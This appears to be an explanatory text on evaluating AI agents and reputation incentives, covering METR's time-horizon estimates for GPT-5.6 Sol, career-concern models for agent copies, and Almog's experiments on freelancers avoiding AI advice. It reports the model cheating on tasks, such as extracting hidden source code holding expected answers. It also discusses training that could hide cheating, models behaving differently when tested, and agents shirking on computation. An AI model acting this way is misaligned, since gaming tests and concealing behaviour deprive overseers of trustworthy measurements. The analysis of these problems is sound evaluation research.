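The research organisation METR estimates the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

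| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

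No choice of scoring solves the problem. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success and 57 percent if the tester discards those tasks. Its honest success rate could have been anywhere from 40 to 70 percent, because nobody knows how many of the tasks it cheated on it could have solved honestly. A tester who discards those tasks assumes that they were no harder than the others, and in METR's case discarding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

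Even a tester who detects every instance of cheating can't subtract it from a score the way Holmstrom's evaluators subtract effort, because cheating replaces the honest result instead of adding a known amount to it. And if some models cheat undetected more than others, a high score may reflect cheating more than ability. Frankel and Kartik studied a similar problem caused by differences in gaming ability.

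Training a model not to cheat could make its cheating harder to find. Suppose it cheats detectably on 20 tasks in 100 and undetectably on 10. A developer that penalised only the detected cases might eliminate all 20. A tester would then find no cheating, although the model would still cheat on 10 tasks. METR expressed a similar worry, and was reassured that this model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model on the content of its reasoning. Such training might have taught the model to conceal its intentions.

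Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently elsewhere. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, but a model can do that without concern for its own future. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

### AI agents with track records

AI agents that do jobs for clients could acquire their own reputations. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that clients may be slow to hire a new agent with little public record, because benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to real work. It also describes a possible hidden action, saving money by using less computation than the job needs. Researchers still disagree about whether AI agents would shirk this way.

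Agents differ from human workers because a developer can run many copies at once, as *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out in extending a model of their labour market to many periods. Copying changes the strength of career concerns. Suppose an agent does n jobs in each of two years, and ability and the luck in each job have a variance of 1. As with the official who had n tasks, an extra unit of effort on one first-year job raises the agent's reputation by 1/(1 + n). That reputation sets the price of all n jobs in the second year, so without discounting the total return is

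return to effort = n/(1 + n)

This is 0.5 for a single worker, as in the original example, and 0.999 for an agent with 1,000 jobs a year. A developer that collected the pay for every copy would have an almost efficient incentive to make each one work well, but a copy that cared only about the pay for its own next job would have almost none, because its effort would raise that pay by only 1/1,001.

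The calculation does not show that any agent cares about future pay. To test this, an experimenter could give identical agents the same jobs and let ratings affect future work for only half of them. If that half worked harder, they might still be imitating the human workers described in the text that language models are trained on. Adding a third group, for whom good ratings led to less future work, would help distinguish imitation from a response to the reward.

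### People who avoid AI advice to protect their standing

There is stronger evidence that people worry about how their own use of AI makes them look. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The job paid $10, and 30 percent of workers would receive an offer to repeat it for $20, based partly on an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

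Workers adopted the AI's recommendation in 30.5 percent of cases when the evaluator could not see whether they had done so, and in 26.2 percent when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent when their reliance was visible. They also spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their strong record on the platform did not remove the effect.

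The workers knew that the evaluator's task was to predict accuracy on the same AI-assisted task. A rational evaluator would have little reason to penalise someone for reaching the right answer by taking advice. But when Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on choosing accurate people. Workers who avoided the advice were therefore responding to a real prejudice among evaluators, much like the managers who chose the strategy that investors favoured.

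Almog also let workers choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise. When the feedback would reveal how much they had relied on AI, more than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgement. They apparently feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that visibility changes behaviour, but concern for a reputation for ability may not fully explain the change. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants also used AI advice less when others would see it, even though those people's opinions did not affect their pay or future work. Some of the Upwork workers may likewise have been avoiding embarrassment.

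Evidence on established professions is less direct. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and thought that those who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. That gives doctors a reason to hide or ignore AI advice, but it doesn't show that they do so with real patients. Almog also cites Angelova and colleagues, who found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny. The greater scrutiny came near re-election, so the judges' incentives changed along with their visibility.

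A hospital could learn more by randomly varying whether supervisors see how often a doctor follows AI advice, while always showing them how patients fared. Prat's argument for judging advisers by results alone may apply here, because Almog's workers were more accurate when the evaluator could not see how they reached their answers.
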